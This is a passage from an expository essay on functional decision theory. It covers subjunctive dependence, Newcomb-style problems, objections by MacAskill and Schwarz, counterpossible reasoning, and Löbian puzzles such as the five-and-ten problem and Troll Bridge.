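Functional decision theory (FDT) replaces the single diagram with a general account of which things vary together. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, but if one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. Neither influences the other, and although they probably have a common cause in the history of engineering, their agreement does not depend on one. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would also agree.

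When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. They count ordinary causation as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a clerk in Paris writes down whatever her calculator shows, her note depends on the result both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone does not qualify. The calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but if the clerk had bought a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink.

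Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that when an FDT agent imagines a function giving a result it does not actually give, she imagines every system that computes the function giving that same result. In the Wednesday case, these systems are you and Tuesday's program. A predictor who thinks about you without running a program is slightly different, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if she has an accurate model of how you decide, you have a kind of twin in her mind.

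### The rule

Their formula for the choice of an FDT agent is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is one of the available acts, and "argmax" picks the act that makes the expression after it largest.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E is its average, weighted by probability.
- x is what the agent has observed.
- P is her set of probabilities. It covers the results of calculations as well as ordinary events, so it might include a probability that 6288 + 1048 is 7336.
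- G is a graph of what depends on what. Besides causal arrows, it has arrows from the output of a function to whatever computes or models that function.
- FDT(P, G, x), where it appears on the right, is the name of a node in her own graph. It stands for the output of this very calculation for an agent with these probabilities, this graph and these observations.
- do(… = a) is Pearl's operation from the causal formula, applied here to that node.

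The agent can reason about the output of her calculation while she is still carrying it out, without circularity, because she needs only a name for the output, not its value. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to write a program that contains an accurate description of itself, and so can refer to its own output.

A causal agent sets the node for her act instead of the node for the calculation. CDT and FDT give different advice only if something else in the graph depends on the calculation. If her act causes everything correlated with it, EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend the same thing.

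In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the calculation. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that the box is full is 0.99 when the node is set to "one box" and 0.01 when it is set to "two boxes". The values are therefore the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

The smoking lesion needs a different graph, since the lesion does not compute or model anything. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to someone with the lesion and −$1 to someone without it, and that the agent cannot tell which tastes she has. There are then two calculations she might be running, one for each set of tastes, and the lesion determines which of them controls her act. Let p be her probability that she has the lesion. If she has it, her 1 per cent chance of survival is worth $10,000; if not, her 99 per cent chance is worth $990,000.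 Suppose also that she would refrain if she had the tastes of someone without the lesion. The calculation for a smoker's tastes then gives:

- smoking: p × 11,000 + (1 − p) × 990,000
- refraining: p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × 990,000

The value p is the same in both lines because no arrow leads from the calculation to the lesion. Smoking is better by $1,000p, or $500 if she thinks she has a 50% chance of having the lesion. She would also smoke in Neal's altered version of the story, in which the lesion changes how people decide, because her procedure's answer does not determine whether she has the lesion, even though the lesion may determine which procedure she runs.

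Under this rule, the agent therefore one-boxes and smokes, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could consistently choose. But this result depends mostly on the graph, which the agent must already have. Pearl developed methods for finding causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for the non-causal ones, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

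### Being almost sure of a full box

An FDT agent who follows this reasoning can foresee that she will almost certainly take one box, so she becomes about 99 per cent sure that the box is full. A causal agent who was equally sure that the box is full would take both boxes.

| Agent who is 99% sure that the box is full | Chance of a full box if she supposes two-boxing | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
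| Causal agent | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| FDT agent | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The FDT agent is 99 per cent confident that the million is in the box because she expects to take only that box. She does not hold this confidence fixed when she evaluates taking both. If she took both, the calculation would have come out differently for someone in her position, and a good predictor would have expected that. So however confident she is of the million, she is not tempted to take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

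She compares her options by setting the node directly, without dividing by the probability of the act, so certainty about her own choice does not cause her the trouble it causes an evidential agent. She also still counts Tuesday's program when she already knows what she will do, because she never valued her act for what it would reveal. However, the comparison requires her to suppose that a fixed calculation gives an answer it does not give.

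Yudkowsky and Soares use the same idea against the dominance argument. They say that changing the act while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on their paper, objects that causal theorists don't imagine this. When they ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine that your decision function gives that answer. But if Tuesday's program ran the same function on the same inputs, it must have given that answer too, unless one of the two systems went wrong. A causal agent can accept this and say that something did go wrong in the imagined case, as with the small miracle in Lewis's account. Her scenario is then logically consistent, but she is judging one-boxing by what would happen if she did it through a malfunction.

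### What counts as the same function

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) denies that there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. He describes a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If people there use the sign as we do, the calculator works out the sum and then gives the negative of the answer. If they use it in the opposite way, it computes what ours does. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machine itself determines which description is right. If he is right, there is no fact about whether Tuesday's program ran your procedure, and FDT recommends one box on one reading of the program's output and two on another.

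A commenter on MacAskill's essay replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other. If your simulation says "une boîte" where you say "one box", you can still work out what follows from both of you giving equivalent answers. The predictor fills the box when the program says "une boîte", so the problem specifies which correspondence matters. The program may also run faster than you and use more power, but the money does not depend on these differences.

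Another reply is that FDT never required the two systems to compute the same function. Let f be the function you use to decide. Tuesday's program computes f, so its prediction depends on what f outputs. A second predictor might read a description of f and prove a theorem about its output. She computes a different function, which takes f as its *input* and returns "fill the box" or "leave it empty", but her prediction still depends on what f outputs. In the same way, someone who works out whether 6288 + 1048 is even is not computing the sum, but her answer depends on it. The foreign calculator's display also depends on the sum, whatever the minus sign means. A third predictor looks only at your passport. Her input is your nationality, and her calculation doesn't involve f.

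This answers the puzzle about notation but not a second one that MacAskill raises. Most accounts of physical computation say that a system computes a function if its physical states can be matched with the steps of the computation. Because there are so many ways to match them, these accounts imply that many systems run many computations at once. If part of the US economy happened to match an FDT agent's deliberation, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different choice.

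One could require the match to hold for other inputs too. A calculator gives the right answer when you type in a new sum, but you couldn't use a match between your thoughts and last year's economy, drawn up after the event, to predict what the economy will do when you face a new problem. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind in the comments on MacAskill's essay, agrees that a good account must rule out such matches and regards them as one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He adds that we need facts about computation anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. That is a reason to want an account, but critics who doubt that there are such facts can also doubt them in the case of suffering.

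### How close a copy must be

In the formula, the agent sets the node FDT(P, G, x), which she seems to share only with agents who have exactly her probabilities, graph and observations. A twin who remembers a different breakfast has a different P and so a different node. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this strictness in the smoking case, where the agent supposes a different answer for one set of tastes and leaves the answer for the other set unchanged.

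Elsewhere Yudkowsky and Soares need a much looser standard for when two agents run the same computation. In one example, ten people each decide whether to pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. They say that ten FDT agents would vote, because each knows that the others reason as she does. In another example, someone who hates exercise goes to the gym today because she will face a similar choice next week and expects to decide it the same way. No two voters have all the same beliefs, and the woman will have new memories next week. The reasoning works only if the graph links the nodes of agents whose differences do not matter, and the theory has no rule for deciding which differences matter.

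Even a very weak link is enough for an FDT agent to take one box, because the threshold for the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005, the same as under EDT. She would therefore take one box even if Tuesday's program were a crude model of her, provided that it modelled how she decides.

Schwarz thinks that FDT treats too much as depending on an agent's choice. On his reading, the agent supposes that FDT in general recommends an option, which would change the behaviour of every FDT agent in history who faced the same problem. In his example, a man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed.

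Suppose that existing without children is worth $1,000,000 to him, that having children would reduce this to $600,000, and that there is an even chance that his father used FDT. Under FDT, having children is worth $600,000 and not having them is worth only $500,000, because the calculation for not having them includes an even chance that he was never born. So he has children and is miserable. A causal agent in his place would remain childless and keep the $1,000,000.

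The man already knows what his father did, so his choice is no evidence about it, but the father's decision still counts against staying childless. A defender of FDT could point out that a father who followed causal decision theory would have had no children, so a son who follows it owes his comfortable life to a father who followed some other theory. Schwarz replies to a similar comment that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. It is hard to find one without counting people who never existed as doing worse.

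He also asks why the agent should suppose anything about a mathematical function. She could instead suppose that *she* is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility. This supposition would still change Tuesday's program, because the predictor made it from her, but not what the man's father did or what an alien who arrived at the same theory independently would do. A person who cares only about copies made from her might prefer this supposition. The voters could not use it, since nobody copied them from one another.

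Even with the wider supposition, one has to decide how much of the function changes. If giving a different answer to your problem would also have changed FDT's answers to other problems, Schwarz points out, the theory could recommend an act in one situation because of the advantages of a different act in another.

### From a trait to a model

A predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two does not run or represent your decision procedure, so MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends taking both boxes against her. He thinks the same holds for most other realistic predictors. He finds this awkward for FDT, which people adopted partly because it recommends taking one box, since the usual argument for one-boxing did not depend on how the predictor makes her forecast.

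Some defenders of FDT accept the verdict. The commenter who called the calculators isomorphic says that you should obviously take both boxes against a predictor who goes by nationality, because your choice does not affect what she believes about you. Demski distinguishes "evidential" from "functional" Newcomb problems and suggests that FDT needs to recommend one-boxing only in the second kind, in which case it would agree with Neal about predictors who use categories. MacAskill is right that this gives something up. FDT will disappoint anyone who one-boxes because of the predictor's record, since her record could be just as good if she went by nationality, but it will not disappoint people who one-box because Tuesday's program decides as they do.

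The idea of binding oneself in advance helps explain why the predictor's method should matter. If you had firmly resolved on Sunday to take one box, Monday's scan would have recorded the resolution and the program would have acted on it, but your passport would have been the same. Only the first predictor responds to how you decide, even if both have been right equally often.

MacAskill replies that there is no sharp line between cases like the lesion and cases with a predictor. In his first example, a physical condition inclines people to one-box and also causes money to appear in the box. This is like the lesion case, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. In his second example, somebody examines people for the condition and puts the money in the box for those who have it. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to recommend one-boxing here because an agent is making a prediction, and he finds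 it arbitrary that this should make such a difference.

Vaniver, a commenter who had edited Levinstein and Soares's paper, denies that FDT has this consequence. If the condition does not depend on your decision, neither does the report of someone who looks at it, and you should still take both boxes, whether a person or a chemical reaction fills the box.

MacAskill's other sequence is harder to answer. He imagines the physical condition gradually growing more complicated until it is a full model of you. At some point a tiny physical change must turn it into a predictor, and the advice then changes from two boxes to one. Vaniver answers that choices often change abruptly like this. If one hotel gradually becomes more expensive, at some point a one-penny increase makes you switch to the other.

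But the two hotels are almost equally good at that penny, so a mistake about where to switch matters little. In MacAskill's sequence, however, the values also jump if a process either models you or does not. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 just before the process starts to model you, and one-boxing is better by $979,000 just after, if the model is right 99 per cent of the time.

Uncertainty smooths this out for an agent who does not know what kind of predictor she faces. Let w be her probability that the predictor has a perfect model of her, and suppose that otherwise it predicts from a trait of hers. The advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing is then 1,000,000w − 1,000 dollars, which changes gradually with w and reaches zero when w is 0.001. This does not help an agent who knows exactly how the process works but is unsure whether it counts as a model. For her, the advantage would change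 gradually only if subjunctive dependence itself came in degrees.

Demski suggests how your choice might be linked to a prediction based on your being Scottish. Perhaps 10 per cent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is part of why they, and you, choose as you do. If you suppose that you chose differently, you should perhaps suppose that those 10 per cent did too. The predictor's opinion of Scots would then change slightly, though perhaps not enough to alter what she does. This would give a gradual scale from predictions based on nationality to predictions based on simulation, but nobody has said how to calculate where a prediction falls on it.

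### Whether FDT agents end up richer

Yudkowsky and Soares base most of their case on results. Against a reliable predictor, FDT agents usually get $1,000,000 and causal agents get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whatever theory you hold, you should be glad to hear that your daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if loving parents had to keep the correct theory of rationality from their children.

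They also discuss a version of Death in Damascus in which Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. An FDT agent sees that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. A causal agent who follows a procedure that Joyce proposed ends up 50.05 per cent confident that she will stay, which makes the two cities look equally good to her. She acts as if she had about an even chance of escape, although she knows she has none. If she is offered a truly random coin for one dollar, which even Death cannot predict, she turns it down because she calculates that it would not improve her chances, when in fact it would raise them from zero to one half. Schwarz says that most causal theorists would not agree that their theory gets such cases wrong, but turning down the coin looks at least as strange as passing up $1,000.

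The traditional reply to the argument from riches is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could also give a fortune to everyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that would not make the rule a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we already know from other cases that the alphabetical rule is bad, whereas the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is rational. They limit their claim to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem at hand. They have not been able to construct a seemingly fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

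They admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, but an FDT agent always loses this game and a causal agent might win. It seems right to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a causal agent who has to act differently from a copy of *herself*, but there is no general method for finding the matching game.

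Schwarz sees a deeper problem with the word "depends". If it means that the act is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do best in fair problems. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. There may be a reading on which FDT wins most fair problems, but he thinks only someone who already accepted FDT would choose it.

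Bamberger's objection to comparing average winnings applies here too, since FDT agents do better only because they find full boxes more often. Schwarz accepts that this advantage matters to an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but not to someone already in the situation. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and you know nothing like this will happen to you again. FDT tells you to refuse, because blackmailers seldom approach people who refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since you *are* being blackmailed. He admits he cannot prove it from premises that both sides accept.

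He adds that the engineer could instead build a causal agent with different motives. One who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate with the twin, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the problem practically never arises in a world like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to become more common, because computer programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

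MacAskill separates the question of which act is right from the question of what sort of agent to be or which decision procedure to follow. A causal theorist can evaluate everything by its effects and conclude that defecting against a twin is the right act, but that it is better to be someone who cooperates, for instance if other people can tell what you are like. He also points out that the best procedure depends on the world. For example, if someone burned FDT agents at the stake, you would not want your daughter to be one.

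Demski replies that the theories differ in which decision procedure they recommend. In many of these problems, a CDT or EDT agent who could choose how to make her later decisions would choose FDT, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. In the Wednesday case, a causal agent who could reprogram herself on Sunday would become a one-boxer. If she first got the chance on Tuesday night, after the predictor had filled the box or left it empty, she would stay as she was. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a theory can be correct if it advises its followers to abandon it as soon as they can. They report that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this consequence. Accepting it is at least consistent with the rest of these theorists' view, because the agent's reprogramming would affect the contents of the box if she did it on Sunday but not if she did it on Tuesday night.

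In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to measure performance directly by running a competition between simulated agents with different decision theories, and reports that FDT did well. As Schwarz's objection implies, such a contest tests a theory only in the kind of world the programmer builds.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He cites Levinstein and Soares's statement that EDT gets certain cases right and CDT gets them wrong. He models a population of agents as a system of equations, where each variable is a function of its causes and a random term. One variable represents the theory an agent follows and another represents her own model of the world, which separates her beliefs from the facts. He defines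 a theory's performance as how well the population would do if everyone had to follow it, perhaps because of education or government policy. He also proposes *personal decision theory*, in which each agent maximises what she believes her own utility would be if an outside intervention set her act. He shows that this theory is optimal by his measure under certain assumptions.

His definition makes the claim that FDT agents "win" precise enough to test, but it does not say what makes two systems run the same function. It also makes a theory's merit depend on what happens when people adopt it, which is the engineer's question again. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on when they adopt it. If a causal agent learned before Monday's scan to take one box, she would probably find $1,000,000, but if she learned it on Wednesday morning, she would probably leave with nothing instead of $1,000.

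## Supposing that a fixed program gives a different output

If Tuesday's program is deterministic, it has only one possible output for the inputs it received, just as 6288 + 1048 has only one answer. If that output is "one box", an FDT agent evaluates two-boxing by supposing that the same calculation, on the same inputs, gives "two boxes". Lewis's small miracle doesn't help here, because a few extra neurons firing could change what one person does, but nothing could change the result of the calculation.

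Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call a conditional with such a logically impossible supposition a counterpossible. Standard theories of conditionals make every counterpossible trivially true, as Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles*. On Lewis's account, for example, a conditional is true if its "if" clause holds in no possible world. "If the calculation had yielded two boxes, the opaque box would have been empty" and "If the calculation had yielded two boxes, the opaque box would have been full" are then both true, so an agent can't use such conditionals to compare her options.

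People do seem to reason sensibly about impossible things. Computer scientists can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most of them believe that P does not equal NP. Soares and Fallenstein note that the description would still seem right if somebody proved that the two are not equal.

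FDT's supporters admit that they have no full theory of this kind of reasoning. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares calling this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". Levinstein and Soares also concede that FDT needs a more developed theory of counterpossibles to succeed.

### Supposing a different program instead

Yudkowsky and Soares's agent asks what would happen if the very process she is using to decide reached another conclusion. They reject the alternative of supposing that she used a different process, which might seem easier because an agent could possibly have run a different program.

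They have good reason to insist on the difference, because many programs would take both boxes. One might be greedy and another might misread the labels, and the supposition does not tell you which you would be running. It also gives you no reason to cooperate with a twin who was not copied from you, and neither does Schwarz's proposal that the agent suppose something only about herself.

Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks FDT often doesn't need counterpossibles. "If the winner of the election had been a doctor" can mean that the actual winner went to medical school, or that somebody else won. Similarly, "if my decision procedure had recommended two boxes" can be about the procedure you actually have or about whichever one you would have had. Kocurek argues that the second reading involves nothing impossible and still gives FDT's answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and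 Death in Damascus. The second reading also suits human beings, who rarely know what procedure they follow.

But an agent may have read her own code and be sure that she would be running it whatever it recommended. For her, the two readings are equivalent, and she is back to supposing something impossible. FDT was developed partly for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and these are the agents who most need counterpossibles.

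Philosophers have several accounts of counterpossibles. One adds impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones. *Semantics for Counterpossibles* gives the example of the mathematician Brouwer, who distrusted the law that every statement is either true or false. If there were a counterexample to the law, he would have been right to distrust it. To evaluate this conditional, we look at the impossible worlds most like ours in which the law fails. Brouwer still holds his actual opinions in those worlds, so the conditional is non-trivially true.

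Impossible worlds give an FDT agent conditionals that can be false, but not the ones she wants. Suppose her calculation had yielded "two boxes". In one impossible world, every run of it yields "two boxes", including Tuesday's. In another, arithmetic goes wrong only in her head on Wednesday, and the opaque box is still full. Someone who prefers small departures from reality, as Lewis did, might well call the second world closer, so a defender of FDT needs a reason to prefer the first.

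Schwarz raised a different worry, that probabilities might break down if we suppose a contradiction. If "A and not A" has probability 1, then A and not-A must each have probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent's word "not" may change its meaning under an impossible supposition, while the theorist describing her keeps the ordinary meaning. The theorist's probabilities then still add up to 1. This removes the technical objection, but an agent still has to find out what follows from each impossible supposition. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn this by trial and error, keeping whatever way of supposing earns them the most over a range of typical problems.

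### Five dollars or ten

An agent could try to avoid these problems with plain logic, by looking for proofs of statements such as "if I do this, I get that" and acting on them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that this can fail badly even when the right choice is obvious.

A program chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get more money. It has the source code of itself and of the tiny universe around it, which pays out whatever the program takes. The program searches at length for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

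In formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true because the program does not take the $10. This is a problem only because the program can prove such a statement before it acts, which follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem concerns formal systems strong enough for arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Writing □ for "there is a proof that", the theorem is

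□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a sound system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. This is surprising, because one might expect a sound system to be able to prove this for any statement.

Now let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. If the program searches for long enough, it will find this proof or another that favours the $5, so it takes the $5.
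3. It then gets $5, which makes the first half of P true. It does not take the $10, which makes the second half true as well.
4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
5. The system can carry out this whole argument. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P.
6. The program finds it and takes the $5.

Each of these steps is valid. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof, since the program rejects the $10 based on a conditional that is true only because the program rejects the $10. Searching for longer only makes the program more certain to find the proof. The evidential agent in the cosmic ray problem was stuck in a similar way, but she had to start out almost certain that she would make the worse choice, whereas this program becomes certain through valid reasoning.

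Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example by making the $10 the default and the $5 the act that needs a proof. If the program instead searches short proofs first and acts on whatever it learns about either bill, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs are short too, and they hardly get longer as the universe becomes more complicated. In a universe that pays the same amounts but is harder to analyse, the program finds the spurious proof first.

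A self-fulfilling proof can also be useful. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) considers programs that read each other's code before playing. Suppose each of two programs cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate. The programs don't have to be copies of each other or work out whether they are.

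### Working down from the best outcome

Soares and Fallenstein describe a rule that avoids spurious proofs when a program reasons about itself. The program lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. It takes them in that order, checks for each act whether there is a proof that the act leads to the outcome, and performs the first act that has such a proof.

For example, suppose the program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. There is no proof that either act leads to 3, because the twin does whatever the program does. The next-best outcome is 2, and there is a proof that cooperating leads to it, so the program cooperates. The program needs only a description of the world, because any proof about the payoff has to establish what the twin does. An FDT agent instead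 needs a graph that already shows which things depend on her calculation.

The rule protects the program from spurious proofs. Suppose arithmetic could prove that the program will not perform some act. Anything follows from a false premise, so arithmetic could also prove that this act leads to the best outcome on the list. The program would then perform the act, contradicting the first proof, unless it had already found another act that leads to the best outcome. So if arithmetic is consistent, either the program gets the best outcome, or there is no act that arithmetic can prove it will avoid, and its conditionals are genuine.

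The protection disappears when the rule evaluates another program. Take a program that always outputs "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". It provably never outputs "Medium", so "if it outputs Medium, it gets 3" is provable, and the rule may rank "Medium" as its best option. Anyone who replies that such a program has no options must say how complex a program has to be to count as an agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) raises this question and asks whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count.

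Another problem is that no real computer could follow the rule, because it requires a way to tell whether a proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice rather than give a practical method. A more serious problem is that the rule gives no guidance when chance affects the outcome, or when arithmetic is too weak to prove what the outcome would be. Arithmetic could easily be too weak if other agents are searching for proofs about what the program will do.

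### Troll Bridge

The *chicken rule* can give other agents the same protection. An agent that follows this rule immediately does anything it proves it will not do. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent can never prove that it will avoid an act, so it cannot reject the act because of such a proof.

Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, shows what can go wrong. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through the stream. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading is worth 0, and being on the bridge when a troll blows it up is worth −10. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a bad reason.

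In the version with probabilities, the agent gives probability zero to anything it can disprove. The chicken rule makes it take any act that it gives probability zero, whether that act is crossing the bridge or wading. If neither act has probability zero, it picks the one with the higher expected value, and it wades if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

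That happens only if the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it should assign this disaster some small probability q. Crossing would then be worth 10(1 − q) − 10q, or 10 − 20q, which is better than wading whenever q is below one half. But the agent never makes this calculation, because of another argument from Löb's theorem. Let L be the statement "if I cross, I get −10".

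1. Suppose there is a proof of L, and the agent crosses.
2. The agent believes what it can prove, so it values crossing at −10 and wading at 0. It cannot have crossed because crossing looked better, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if there is a proof of L, then L is true.
4. By Löb's theorem there is a proof of L. The agent believes L and wades through the stream.

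The agent refuses to cross because it is certain that crossing leads to the explosion, not because it is cautious. It would give up a gain of 10 even if it stood to lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion.

Demski calls this "the real smoking lesion". Like Susan, the agent avoids an act because the act would be a sign of something wrong inside it. But Susan could notice her craving, while the agent has nothing similar to notice.

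One commenter on the essay thinks the reasoning is sane for an agent that acts only on proofs. Such an agent would cross only after proving that crossing was safe, and if safety depends on its own consistency, it could prove this only if it were inconsistent. Demski grants that such an agent should not cross, though he still finds its certainty of an explosion odd. He compares the agent to a chess player who assumes only a fool would make a certain move, infers that she would play the rest of the game like a fool if she made it, and so rejects it. She should work out where the move leads before deciding that it is foolish. This objection seems right, and it is strongest against the agent with probabilities, which could have weighed the risk but did not.

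An earlier version of the case, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll. One act yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the other yields 5. This version was meant as a counterexample to another proposed repair, Garrabrant's idea that proof lengths could separate real consequences from spurious ones. Demski concludes that agents face a dilemma. Without something like the chicken rule, they fall for spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but with it they can be persuaded not to cross a safe bridge.

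### Exploration and uncertainty

An agent that faces the same choice many times could try each option now and then. If the program in the five-and-ten problem sometimes took the $10 at random, it would see that it got $10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must not be able to foresee when it will choose at random, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about the others.

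The problem with exploring is that it teaches an agent what happens when it acts out of character. In one example, you apply for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read your source code. She might overlook a rare, random theft, so stealing turns out well whenever you try it as an experiment. But if you stole habitually, she would see that in your code and not hire you.

Newcomb's problem has the same trap. Suppose an agent faces the boxes every day, and the predictor foresees her usual choice but not her random experiments. As long as she usually takes only the opaque box, it contains $1,000,000. When she experiments by taking both, she gets $1,001,000, so she learns to switch. After that, the opaque box is always empty. Her experiments with taking it alone earn nothing, while taking both earns $1,000, so she settles on taking both. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) cite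 a general result from 2021 in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In such environments, agents that learn the value of each act from experience can settle only on ratifiable policies, and may never find the best one.

Exploration does not get an agent past the troll either, since crossing at random is not a good reason to cross. Demski reports that even an agent using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them over time, ends up in the stream. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, until it finds the proof from Löb's theorem and stops. An ordinary learning program that never reasons about its own code can keep crossing if it expected crossing to be good from the start.

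Another repair is to let the agent be unsure of its own output, which it may not know even if it knows its code. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is enough. If an agent is 95 per cent sure that it is in a five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work on the assumption that it is. An uncertain agent may also misjudge what would happen if it acted differently, as in the cosmic ray problem. If the agent does work out what it will do, the problem of acts with probability zero returns.

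Demski has suggested taking conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, much as Spohn did for acts. An agent could then have an opinion about what would follow from crossing that was not fixed by its proofs about whether it will cross. He claims that such an agent could escape both the five-and-ten problem and the troll, though one would still have to say which of these opinions are reasonable.

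### When the agent can compute the prediction

The agent can do just as badly by learning too much about the predictor as it has so far by learning too much about itself.

In the case known as "Agent simulates predictor", the predictor has much less computing power than you do. She cannot simulate you in full, but she can prove simple facts about how you decide. You know her program and are fast enough to run it before you choose. If she did simulate you in full, you would have to simulate her simulating you simulating her, and you would never finish.

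Suppose you run the predictor's program and treat the result as a settled fact. Whatever the result, taking both boxes then gets you $1,000 more, so you take both. But the predictor can prove that you will, so she leaves the opaque box empty.

A slower agent who follows FDT cannot work out the prediction in time, but she still treats it as depending on her decision procedure, so she takes one box. The predictor can prove this too and fills the box.

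| Agent | What the predictor proves | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the prediction and makes the best of it | Takes both boxes | $1,000 |
| Cannot compute the prediction, and follows FDT | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Computes the prediction, but takes one box whatever it is | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |

The prediction is a fixed mathematical fact for all three agents. The first agent does worse because, once she knows this fact, she stops varying it when she imagines choosing differently.

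Soares and Fallenstein discuss a similar game by Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an agent that can simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human doesn't know in detail how the agent works, but he has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since anything higher would get it nothing. The agent therefore gets $8 less than the human, despite being the better predictor. If the human had known that the agent would write 5 whatever its simulation showed, the sensible choice would have been to write 5 as well.

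As the third agent in the table suggests, one remedy is to decide how to respond to each possible result before running the calculation. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor who tells you her prediction can steer you only through your pattern of responses, which you choose. Deciding in advance is updateless reasoning applied to mathematical facts instead of observations.

It is hard to say which facts an agent should treat in this way. She cannot ignore all of mathematics, since she needs some of it to work out that the predictor's program responds to her. Demski objects that an agent who sets aside everything she has proved has no reason to trust her beliefs about how programs are connected with behaviour. So she has to use the proof that the predictor models her while ignoring the calculation of what the predictor concluded. Demski and Garrabrant list the general problem as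 an open one in decision theory.

### Doing without counterpossibles

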